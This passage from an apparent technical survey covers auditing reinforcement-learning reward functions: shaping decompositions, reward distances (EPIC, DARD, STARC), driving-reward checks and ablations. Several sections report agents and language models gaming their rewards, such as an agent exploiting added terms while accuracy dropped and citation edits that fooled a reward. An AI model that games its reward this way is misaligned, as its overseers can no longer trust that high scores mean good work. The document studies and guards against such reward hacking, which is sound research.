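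Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward function on a finite set of moves splits in this way into a potential-based part and a residual, and that the split is unique once the auditor has chosen a weight for each move. The residual is the smallest reward, in the least-squares sense, that differs from the original only by shaping. With equal weights, the residual rewards on the moves out of a state sum to γ times those on the moves in, which is a convenient check on the calculation. At B, for example, the outgoing sum is 0.32, which is 0.9 times the incoming sum of 0.36.

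The calculation is exact when the potentials fit in a table. With continuous states, the auditor has to approximate the potential, and a poor approximation leaves a residual that comes from the approximation rather than the reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested a method of this kind on a point moving along a line. The method gave a distance of 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two rewards that differ only by shaping, and the full set of comparisons took 31 hours.

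### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

An auditor may have only the complete training reward and not know which parts are shaping. The residual then includes the task itself, and least squares tends to make that residual hard to read. For example, a reward of 1 for moving from A to B and 0 for the other moves would become the three numbers in the last column of the table.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, look for a version that a person can understand. Their method works on any reward function r that the auditor can evaluate:

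1. Collect a set of moves, either every possible move in a small world or a sample from an agent's behaviour.
2. Represent the potential Φ as a table or a small neural network.
3. Compute the equivalent reward r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) on these moves and give it a cost. The sparse cost is the average of |r′| or of log(1 + |r′|), and is low when most rewards are near zero. The smooth cost applies the same functions to the change in r′ from one step to the next.
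4. Adjust Φ by gradient descent to lower the cost, leaving r unchanged, and then plot r′.

Jenner and Gleave recommend trying several cost functions and showing the user all the results, because a reward can be simple in more than one way. In the three-state example, minimizing the sparse cost can express the mismatch as either a bonus of 1 for entering the detour or a penalty of 1 for going direct. Both versions are equally sparse and correct, but a reader might react to them quite differently.

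They first tested the method on 10-by-10 grids. One reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised each with three kinds of shaping: the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random potentials. The search recovered a reward close to the original every time, even for the path reward, which was not sparse.

Preprocessing helped less with learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models for the same grids on artificial comparisons and on demonstrations by an expert agent. After preprocessing, the models trained on comparisons still looked very noisy, although the goal tended to stand out a little more. The models trained on demonstrations were even further from the true reward. Jenner and Gleave conclude that these models had not just learned a complicated but valid shaping of the true reward, and that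 the remaining noise was probably error.

Their experiment with mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, supports this reading. They trained one reward model on comparisons based on a heavily shaped reward, to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Preprocessing made the model's output much simpler but left some noise. When they shaped the true reward directly, with no learned model, preprocessing removed two simple kinds of shaping completely and most of a more complex kind. The noise in the learned model's output therefore probably came from the model itself, although part of it could be shaping that preprocessing failed to remove.

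The method works without knowledge of the true reward, which is a great advantage in an audit, but somebody has to look at the plot and recognise what is wrong. Jenner and Gleave also warn that an agent trained on the simplified reward may not behave like one trained on the original.

### Distances that ignore shaping

With a second reward function for comparison, an auditor can measure how far apart the two are after removing shaping from both. Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It converts each reward R to a canonical form:

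C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E averages over a random action A and two random states S and S′, drawn independently. If R contains shaping, the first term in the average cancels Φ(s′), the second cancels Φ(s), and the third cancels the constant left over. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite rewards.

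Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where the agent must get around a wall. They compared several rewards with the true one, using moves from a random agent, an expert or a mixture of both. They then trained agents on each reward and measured the agents' return under the true reward.

| Training reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return |
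|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the learned rewards, a small distance predicted a good agent. The researchers designed Mirage to defeat the method. It matched the true reward everywhere except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. The random agent rarely went there and the expert almost never did, so Mirage looked better than any learned reward when judged on either agent's moves. Only the mixture exposed the fault. A test that treats the reward as a black box cannot find a fault in a place it never samples.

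EPIC's guarantee also depends on coverage. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy for one reward, when judged by another reward R, loses at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy for R. Here D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards, ‖R‖ measures the size of R, and K is the largest factor by which either best policy makes some move more often than the sample does. If the auditor samples all combinations of state, action and next state equally, K can be as large as the number of combinations. For the Hungry-Thirsty grid this is 144² × 6, or about 124,000. With γ = 0.99 the bound becomes roughly 200 million times ‖R‖D, which still holds but is useful only if D is tiny.

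Another weakness of EPIC's canonical form is that it requires a reward for jumping from any state to any other, because S and S′ are independent. In the three-state example, it requires rewards for all nine pairs of states, though the agent can make only three moves. A formula in code will usually return a sensible number for an impossible jump, but a network trained on real moves may return an arbitrary one.

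Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, addressed this with DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. It uses a model of the environment to predict which states could follow s and s′, and averages over those instead of over all states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a possible successor of s, and S″ is a possible successor of s′. The last term can still pair states that do not follow each other, but those states are usually close together.

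Wulfe and colleagues tested a reward that matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and returned random noise on impossible ones. An agent trained on it did very well. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD but 0.64 under EPIC. With a simulated robot arm, EPIC also ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. The reward that trained an agent to a return of 82.3 had an EPIC distance of 0.182, while the one that produced a return of only 32.8 had a distance of 0.165. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, but that difference is too small to indicate such a large drop in return. In the other environment, a reward with a DARD distance of 0.110 trained a good agent, so no single threshold separates good rewards from bad ones.

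DARD needs an accurate model of the environment, and it can work poorly when the agent moves in tiny steps and the reward changes gradually. Nearby moves then earn almost the same reward, so noise in the reward model can dominate the comparison.

### STARC and its bounds

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) showed that neither measure has the guarantees an auditor would want. DARD has no proven bound on lost return, and impossible moves can still affect it. EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward values, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return. Because both measures remove only shaping, they can also show a difference where there is none in practice. They would treat the double reward for thirst in the Hungry-Thirsty grid as a real change, although it only redistributes reward between chance outcomes.

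STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that removes both shaping and this kind of redistribution. The first step puts each reward in a standard form. One option is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is a state that really can follow and V(s) is the return from s under a fixed policy, such as acting at random. The second step divides each result by its size, and the third measures the distance between them.

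In the three-state example, a random agent picks each route half the time, so V(A) = −1.5 and V(B) = −3. The standard form of the altered term is then 0.5 for A to B, 0 for B to C and −0.5 for A to C. These values differ from the least-squares residual, but in both cases the detour totals 1 more than the direct route.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove a bound for any pair of policies. Let J be the return under the reference reward and d the distance between the two rewards. If the training reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

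J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (J_max − J_min) × d

where J_max and J_min are the best and worst possible returns and U is a constant for the given environment. A second theorem gives a lower bound of the same form: for some such pair, the loss is at least L × (J_max − J_min) × d, with a smaller constant L. A large distance therefore means that training could do real damage, not just that the numbers look different. The theorems do not make a distance of 0.1 equal to a loss of 10%, because that depends on the constants.

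In 49,152 comparisons between rewards in small random worlds, the correlation between distance and lost return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC and 0.873 for another version of STARC.

Estimates are less accurate in larger environments. Skalse and colleagues compared several rewards for a simulated robot arm with the true reward, using a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2. A reward that differed only by shaping scored 0.90 when it should have scored 0. One with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38, and the exact opposite of the true reward 1.71. The order is right, which Skalse and colleagues consider good enough for ranking rewards, but the estimates are too inaccurate for an auditor who wants to know whether a term is pure shaping. As a precaution, an auditor can add some known shaping to the reference reward and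 measure that too, to see how large an estimate a harmless term produces.

Distance scales also need care. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, and describes unrelated rewards as about 0.5 apart. But with the usual measure of length, they would be about 0.71 apart, as they are under EPIC.

| Distance | What it ignores | What it needs besides the two rewards | Proven bound on lost return |
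|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping and scale | Rewards for all pairs of states, including impossible moves | Upper bound for best policies, if the sample covers their moves |
| DARD | Shaping and scale | A model of the environment | None |
| STARC | Shaping, scale and redistribution | Samples from the environment and the value of one fixed policy | Upper and lower bounds for all policies |

Skalse and colleagues say STARC takes little computation, but Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that estimating a policy's value can take as much computation as training a policy, the step these distances are supposed to avoid. Their own measure, SRRD, adds further averages to EPIC's canonical form so that it handles missing data better. They point out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of states but fewer than 400 possible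 single steps, so most of the rewards that EPIC needs may not exist. In their tests, from grids to the video game StarCraft II, SRRD was better than the earlier measures at recognising rewards that came from the same agent.

All of these distances need a reference reward, which an auditor seldom has outside benchmarks. A reference is easier to find for a single suspicious term, because the auditor can compare the training reward with and without that term. For a reward model, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several models by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models learned from the same people, since they may all have learned the same mistake.

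### Why a residual is not yet a verdict

A term may leave a remainder because it encodes something the designers want, as a penalty for fuel use does. The split separates the part of a term that cannot change the best policy from the part that can, but it doesn't show what the designers intended.

A residual can also appear because the auditor's fitted potential leaves out variables that the designer's potential uses. A potential fitted to states alone will not reproduce one that depends on time or the action. Nor will the fit succeed if the designer's potential uses the agent's speed and the auditor recorded only its position. The auditor should refit the potential with the missing variables before treating a residual as a fault.

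Even a genuine residual may have no effect in the agent's environment. The altered term in the three-state example favours the detour by 1, which changes nothing if the direct route is better by 5. Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards for a small grid that are 0.27 apart under EPIC. One gives a penalty of 1 for leaving the middle row, and the other puts a cliff beside that row with a penalty of 4. If every move succeeds, the best policy under both rewards is to walk along the middle. If the agent sometimes slips, the cliff makes it better to take a penalty of 1 and walk further away. Someone who compared the trained agents only where every move succeeds would have called the rewards equivalent.

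### How much harm a residual can do

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call an imperfect reward unhackable if it never ranks a policy above one that is truly better, and they prove that imperfect rewards hardly ever meet this condition. If an agent may follow any policy, including one that acts partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one rates all policies the same.

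A simplified version of the argument assumes that both rewards have the same best policy and the same worst policy. An agent could choose between these two at random at the start of each episode, and the more often it chose the best one, the higher it would score under both rewards. Now suppose that a third policy scores the same as a mixture that picks the best policy 70% of the time under the training reward, but only the same as a 40% mixture under the true reward. The third policy then scores higher than a 55% mixture under the training reward and lower under the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, which means that both rank all policies identically.

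Considering only policies that come close to the highest training reward, or only those that are almost free of randomness, does not help. Unhackable pairs exist when the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward of 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable, although it omits the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

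An auditor therefore learns almost nothing by asking whether a term makes the reward hackable. The answer is yes for any residual, however small, unless it amounts to redistribution or to a rescaling of the original reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackable rewards often do no harm in practice. They still regard learned rewards as almost certainly hackable, and recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive".

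The size of the residual is more informative. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the difference between two rewards limits how much any policy's return can differ between them, and uses this to bound the loss from optimising the wrong one. If the residual is always between −ε and ε, it can change a policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ), the total from receiving ε at every step. The agent may overrate its chosen policy and underrate the best one by this amount each, so it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a residual of at most 0.001 can reduce the return over an episode by no more than 0.2, and one of at most 0.01 by no more than 2. Whether a loss of 2 is large depends on the returns available in the task. The auditor can rely on the bound only if they know the largest residual across every move the agent might make, which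 a sample cannot guarantee.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives a much narrower guarantee, which covers only the policy that is best under the repaired training reward and a reference policy that the designers already have. It proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired reward and the true reward do not rank these two policies in opposite orders. This is closer to what a designer needs to know before replacing an old policy with a new one. To check it directly, an auditor would have to train the new policy and judge its results by something other than the reward function.

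## Comparing the reward with human judgements of outcomes

People can rarely write down the reference reward that distances such as STARC require, but they often agree that one outcome is better than another. An auditor can use this agreement to check a reward function without training anything. The auditor describes two outcomes, one clearly better than the other, and adds up the rewards for each. The auditor then looks for a reversal, in which the worse outcome has the higher return.

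Knox's lecture compares two cars. One stays parked and earns 0 at every step. The other earns 1 for progress at each of four steps, then crashes and earns −1. The returns are 0 and 3, so the reward function ranks the crash above staying parked. The fault appears only in the totals, because rewarding progress and penalizing a crash each look reasonable alone. Knox knows of no more powerful way to find misalignment in a reward function than comparing its ranking of outcomes with human judgement.

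The auditor can then recompute the returns without a suspicious term. Without the progress reward, the crash has a return of −1 and the parked car has a return of 0, which is the right order. But raising the crash penalty above 4 would also restore the order, so the comparison shows that the two terms are out of proportion but doesn't identify which one is wrong.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

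This comparison is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues applied to 19 publications on autonomous driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, largely by writing to the authors. A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a problem, while failing one of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What counts as failing | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no safeguard for the best policy | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a safeguard |
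| 2. Preference order | A clearly worse outcome has the higher return | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | A trained agent's bad habit raises its return | One mild case |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
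| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until agents behaved well | 8 of 8 whose authors described the process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

In the shaping check, a reviewer first looks for rewards that encourage behaviour instead of measuring outcomes. The reviewer then checks whether the designers used a method known to preserve the best policy, or at least argued persuasively that their shaping was safe. All eight papers mixed shaping with the true reward, but only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those two, on a racing game, also reported that the cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track. Only three of the eight reported returns. When a paper reports only other measures, such as the number of collisions, readers cannot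 easily tell whether the agent learned badly or learned exactly what the reward encouraged.

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a parked car with a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway to the destination. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate both returns, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that crashed a higher return than the parked car. In one of the seven, a collision subtracts 10 and driving at 80 km/h adds 1 per step, so ten steps at that speed offset the penalty for a crash.

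Knox and colleagues calculated these returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 50 after 300 steps counts for only about 2.5 at the start. An auditor who wants to predict what a learner will prefer should therefore recalculate the returns with the learner's discount factor.

The loophole check applies the same comparison to a trained agent. When the agent does something undesirable, the auditor estimates the return of that episode and of a copy changed just enough to remove the behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

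The checks for missing and redundant terms need only a list of outcomes that matter. For example, a reward that counts progress but not passenger comfort may produce harsh acceleration. A reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts the same damage twice, and Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty so that only one term covers repairs. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes preventing such faults by writing down objectives first, choosing measurable outcomes for them, and only then fitting weights to people's preferences.

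### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward function that prefers parking to a certain crash may still accept far too high a chance of one. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the indifference point, the probability p of arriving safely at which the reward rates driving and staying parked equally:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose the returns are 10 for arrival, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the chance of arriving, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6. Above that, driving has the higher expected return, even if one drive in seven ends in a crash.

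Few people have a feeling for whether 5/6 is acceptable, so Knox and colleagues convert it to kilometres per collision. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash, in this case five. The crash happens halfway, which adds half a route:

Kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

Under this reward, a crash every 55 kilometres is acceptable on a 10-kilometre route. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 50 to about 100,000.

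One of the two rewards that scored parking above a crash comes from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. If we ignore the small penalty per step, ten successful crossings offset one collision.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with the collision rates of US drivers. They roughly estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's usual risk by 37. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would count as acceptable. The human figures cover only collisions reported to the police, but unreported ones are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

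The code around a reward function can also change its risk tolerance. In a lecture, Knox warns about clipping, in which a training program cuts off extreme rewards. His example gives a reward of 1 for arrival and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the program limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision's reward becomes −1, and the indifference point falls from almost certain arrival to an even chance. The auditor therefore has to calculate returns from the rewards that the learner receives.

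One objection to a realistic collision penalty is that it could stop an agent from learning to drive. A beginner crashes often, so it may correctly learn that staying parked earns more reward than driving, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. A penalty that looks too low may therefore be deliberately low to help a beginner learn, but it is a mistake if the designers never raise it.

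### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A single reversal shows that a reward function has a fault, but it does not help a designer choose between two imperfect rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several trajectories, which are records of what an agent did from start to finish. The ranking can also include gambles between trajectories, and it does not have to cover every pair. The score measures how well the order of the returns agrees with the person's order:

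σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with the returns of 10, 0 and −50 and a gamble that has a 90% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

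| Outcome | Expected return | Order by return | Likely human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% arrival, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Of the six pairs, only the gamble and the parked car are in the wrong order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The score counts all pairs equally, however serious the mistake, and in this one the reward ranks a car that crashes on one drive in ten above a parked car. A perfect score can also hide a problem. If the crash penalty were 100, the gamble would return −1 and the score would be 1, but a gamble with a 5% chance of crashing would still return more than staying parked. An auditor should therefore read the list of reversals as well as the score, and include gambles close to the risk that people would accept.

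Potential-based shaping does not affect the score if the trajectories in each pair start in the same state and never end. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the shared starting state is necessary, because some potential can reverse the order of trajectories that start in different states. Recordings that stop early can also produce false reversals, because at γ = 0.99 the last state's potential still has about 13% of its weight after 200 steps.

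Luck can also produce false reversals. In the Hungry-Thirsty grid, suppose two recordings end just after the same meal, and the agent is thirsty again in only one. The thirsty agent's return is 0.5 higher, although most people would prefer the other outcome. This reversal is a false alarm because the doubled reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Comparing the average results of two policies avoids this problem.

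Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose the better of two reward functions for a smaller version of the grid. The practitioners always saw the reward functions and a ranking of 12 trajectories. With only these, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. They also found the task less demanding with this help. They were faster on average with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

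This test was favourable because the ranking came from the number of fed steps, which also determined which agents were better. A real expert would make mistakes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of human judgements in a harder task, setting eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips. Six practitioners then saw the score after every change to the weights, while five saw only the returns for each pair. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group. The groups were too small to measure the size of the benefit precisely, and participants who saw the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

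The number of comparisons an auditor needs depends on the task. In the grid, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to discard poor reward functions for a racing game before training on them. They later found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to be clearly better than chance at predicting which reward function would produce the preferred agent. Their main experiments collected at most 40, so the filter probably contributed little.

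### Finding revealing comparisons automatically

Someone has to think of the crash and the parked car before comparing them. For less familiar tasks, software can generate the comparisons by changing recorded behaviour in ways certain to make it worse. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *HERALD* for language models that search a collection of documents and cite what they find. One edit deleted every search but kept the answer. Another cited a document that did not exist, and a third replaced a citation with one to a real passage the model had never retrieved. Each edited version breaks a rule that the original followed, so nobody has to judge which is better.

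The reward under test combined answer quality, evidence and several penalties. On all 593 questions, answers with either of the first two edits scored lower than the originals. But when a citation was replaced with one to an unretrieved passage, the edited answer scored at least as well as the original on 4.3% of the questions. This rose to 6.7% when Liu and colleagues tried up to eight replacements per question and kept the one with the highest reward. An extra penalty of 1.2 for citing unretrieved passages eliminated all of these cases.

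Adding further penalties brought some of the reversals back. In one case, the edit raised the score by 0.81 under the original reward, and the new penalty turned this gain into a loss of 0.39. But a stricter reward also deducted 0.8 from the unedited version because its citation was missing from a list of approved evidence. The edit replaced that citation and avoided the deduction, so the edited version scored 0.41 higher. An auditor who adds a penalty to fix one reversal should therefore repeat the other comparisons.

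Another approach is to make up outcomes without running the environment. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes outcomes only by their totals, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of lockdowns in a simulated pandemic. A person compares two outcomes at a time, and the program selects the pair whose ranking varies most across the weights that fit the answers so far. The two outcomes differ in at most two totals, which should make them easier to compare. The method is for designing rewards, but an auditor could use such pairs to test an existing reward that is a weighted sum. Some of the made-up outcomes may be impossible, so the auditor would have to check whether a reversal could really happen.

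*CRED* (2026) also chooses the environment, such as the terrain a robot has to cross, so that a person's choice between two routes reveals as much as possible. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) takes part of an agent's behaviour, generates an alternative and shows the average learned reward for each.

These methods may miss a loophole that only strong optimisation would find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* therefore trains a policy on the suspect reward and asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. Where people's judgements disagree with the reward, the method mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour they disliked, because it assumes that most harmful errors are rewards that are too high. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026)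 trains one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploits. Both approaches require training, so they lose the main advantage of comparing returns, which needs none.

### What comparisons miss

The comparison works best when nearly everyone agrees, as they do about crashes. In the racing game, people who knew the game well agreed on only 78.5% of pairs when asked which agent drove better and more fairly. A reward that disagrees with one judge on a fifth of such pairs may therefore match that judge as well as another person would. The auditor can ask several people and count only the reversals on which they agree, but this leaves the disputed cases untested.

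A random sample of 12 trajectories has only about a 1.2% chance of containing a loophole that appears in one trajectory in 1,000. Muslimani and colleagues recommend deliberately including very different behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. Liu and colleagues calculate that even finding no reversals in 593 questions shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below 0.5%. This limit applies to the kinds of edits they tried, not to exploits that nobody thought of.

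We also can't tell from a reversal why a term is there. The progress reward in Knox's example scores a crash higher than parking, whether the designer believed that distance travelled was valuable or only wanted to help an untrained agent start moving. The reward needs repair in either case, but in the second the agent may still need other guidance.

### Whether training reaches the reversal

A reward function can favour an outcome that no agent ever produces. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, even though most of the rewards they could test scored a crash above a parked car. They suggest that trial and error may have removed the worst loopholes. Another reason is that arriving safely normally earns more reward than crashing, so an agent that can drive well has no reason to crash. Scoring a crash above parking becomes dangerous when safe arrival is unlikely,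 for example in a storm, when a sensible driver would stay at home.

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between the behaviour a reward scores highly and what a model does. Their original reward had a real fault, but the fault rarely came into play during training. They trained one model with that reward and another with an added penalty for citing unretrieved passages. The penalty applied to only 18 of the 58,368 trajectories in the second model's training, and the model trained without it never cited an unretrieved passage in 3,840 test answers.

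Shang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this can happen. In their simplified model of training, an answer's influence on the policy is proportional to its probability, so a wrong reward for a very unlikely answer has little effect. They prove that the trained policy stays within a distance ε of the one that correct rewards would produce if the starting probability of all the wrongly scored answers is at most

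2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward, B depends on how the model represents answers, and T is the length of training. If Δ and B are 1 and ε is 0.01, the wrongly scored answers can have a total probability of at most about one in a million when T is 1, and about one in 24 billion when T is 2.

The reply to this objection is that longer or stronger training can reach faults that weaker training missed. The same formula supports this reply. It doesn't prove that the agent will find those faults, but it rules them out for only a limited time. Knox and colleagues make a related point that when reward terms only correlate with good driving, a strong optimiser may increase these terms at the expense of everything else. So even if a reversal did no harm in one training run, there is still reason to repeat the comparison before training for longer or with a more capable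 agent, using outcomes that the new agent could reach.

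## Removing the term and retraining

A comparison of returns can show that a term rewards the wrong outcome, but not whether the term helps an agent learn. Researchers can test that directly with an ablation, in which they train some agents with the term and others without it, keeping everything else the same.

The auditor has to score both groups of agents by the task objective, not the training reward, because a term that adds points raises the training reward even if the agents behave no better. Plotting the score throughout training also helps, because a term can change how fast agents learn, how well they perform in the end, or both.

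In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on nine small grid worlds, with and without shaping that people had written and tuned. In the DoorKey worlds, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table shows how often agents succeeded in the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Success without shaping (%) | Success with shaping (%) |
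|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, small board | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey, large board | 2.3 | 100.0 |
| FourRooms (cross several rooms to a goal) | 27.2 | 17.7 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup (move a ball, unlock a door, fetch a box) | 0.0 | 0.8 |

On the large DoorKey board, agents hardly learn without shaping. This is strong evidence that the shaping helps them learn, but not that it is harmless, since an agent may need a term early in training and exploit it later.

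On the small board, both groups reach the same final performance. If the shaped agents got there sooner, the shaping saved time and did no visible harm. If the two learning curves coincide, the shaping didn't help these agents. It could still matter in situations that rarely come up in training, or another term could be having the same effect. In that second case, removing either term alone changes nothing, but removing both may stop the agent from learning.

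Shaping made agents worse in FourRooms. An auditor should check the early part of the learning curve. If the shaped agents improved faster than the unshaped ones at first but then levelled off lower, the term is the trap that Knox and colleagues describe, and phasing it out may keep the early benefit. If they were behind from the start, the term is probably a mistake. The last task gives almost no evidence about shaping, because neither group learned it.

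Testing on only one benchmark can mislead an auditor about whether a term helps. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a small language model trained to use software tools with a five-term reward. Retraining without the term that scored the arguments of each call lowered the result on one benchmark by 4.2 points but raised it on another, apparently because the model made calls more aggressively. An auditor who had only the second benchmark would have deleted the term.

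The effect can also depend on where a term applies. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) covers agents that operate apps on a screen. Removing the progress reward from failed attempts hurt the agents more than any other change, but adding it to successful attempts also made them worse. Removing the term everywhere would have mixed these two effects.

### Terms that are both needed and exploited

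Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a case where agents did badly both with and without the added reward terms. Verma trained a small language model to answer questions by searching. The main reward was F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. The four added terms rewarded answers based on the retrieved text and penalized extra tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

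With F1 alone, the model made too many tool calls and training collapsed, so Verma stopped the run at about step 600. With all five terms added together, training lasted longer, but the model exploited them. Between steps 500 and 1,000, its reward rose to about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma suspected the limit on response length and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

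An auditor who looked only at the first result would keep the extra terms, and one who looked only at the second would remove them. Verma instead changed how they combine with the main reward:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (extra terms)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so the model can no longer collect the extra rewards while getting everything wrong. Verma reports that this stopped the exploitation, but warns that the extra terms give no guidance if the model almost never gets anything right. The multiplier also removes the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so that answer gets the same reward after one search as after twenty.

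### Ruling out other explanations

Two groups of agents can differ for reasons other than the one the designer has in mind. The auditor can rule out most of these reasons by changing the test.

| Change to the test | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Repeat with new random seeds | One group was lucky |
| Train longer without the term | Agents can manage without the term but need more time |
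| Retune the other weights after removing the term | The designer had tuned the rest of the reward around it |
| Change the algorithm or discount factor | The term helps only one kind of learner |
| Fade the term out during training | Agents need the term permanently, not just at the start |
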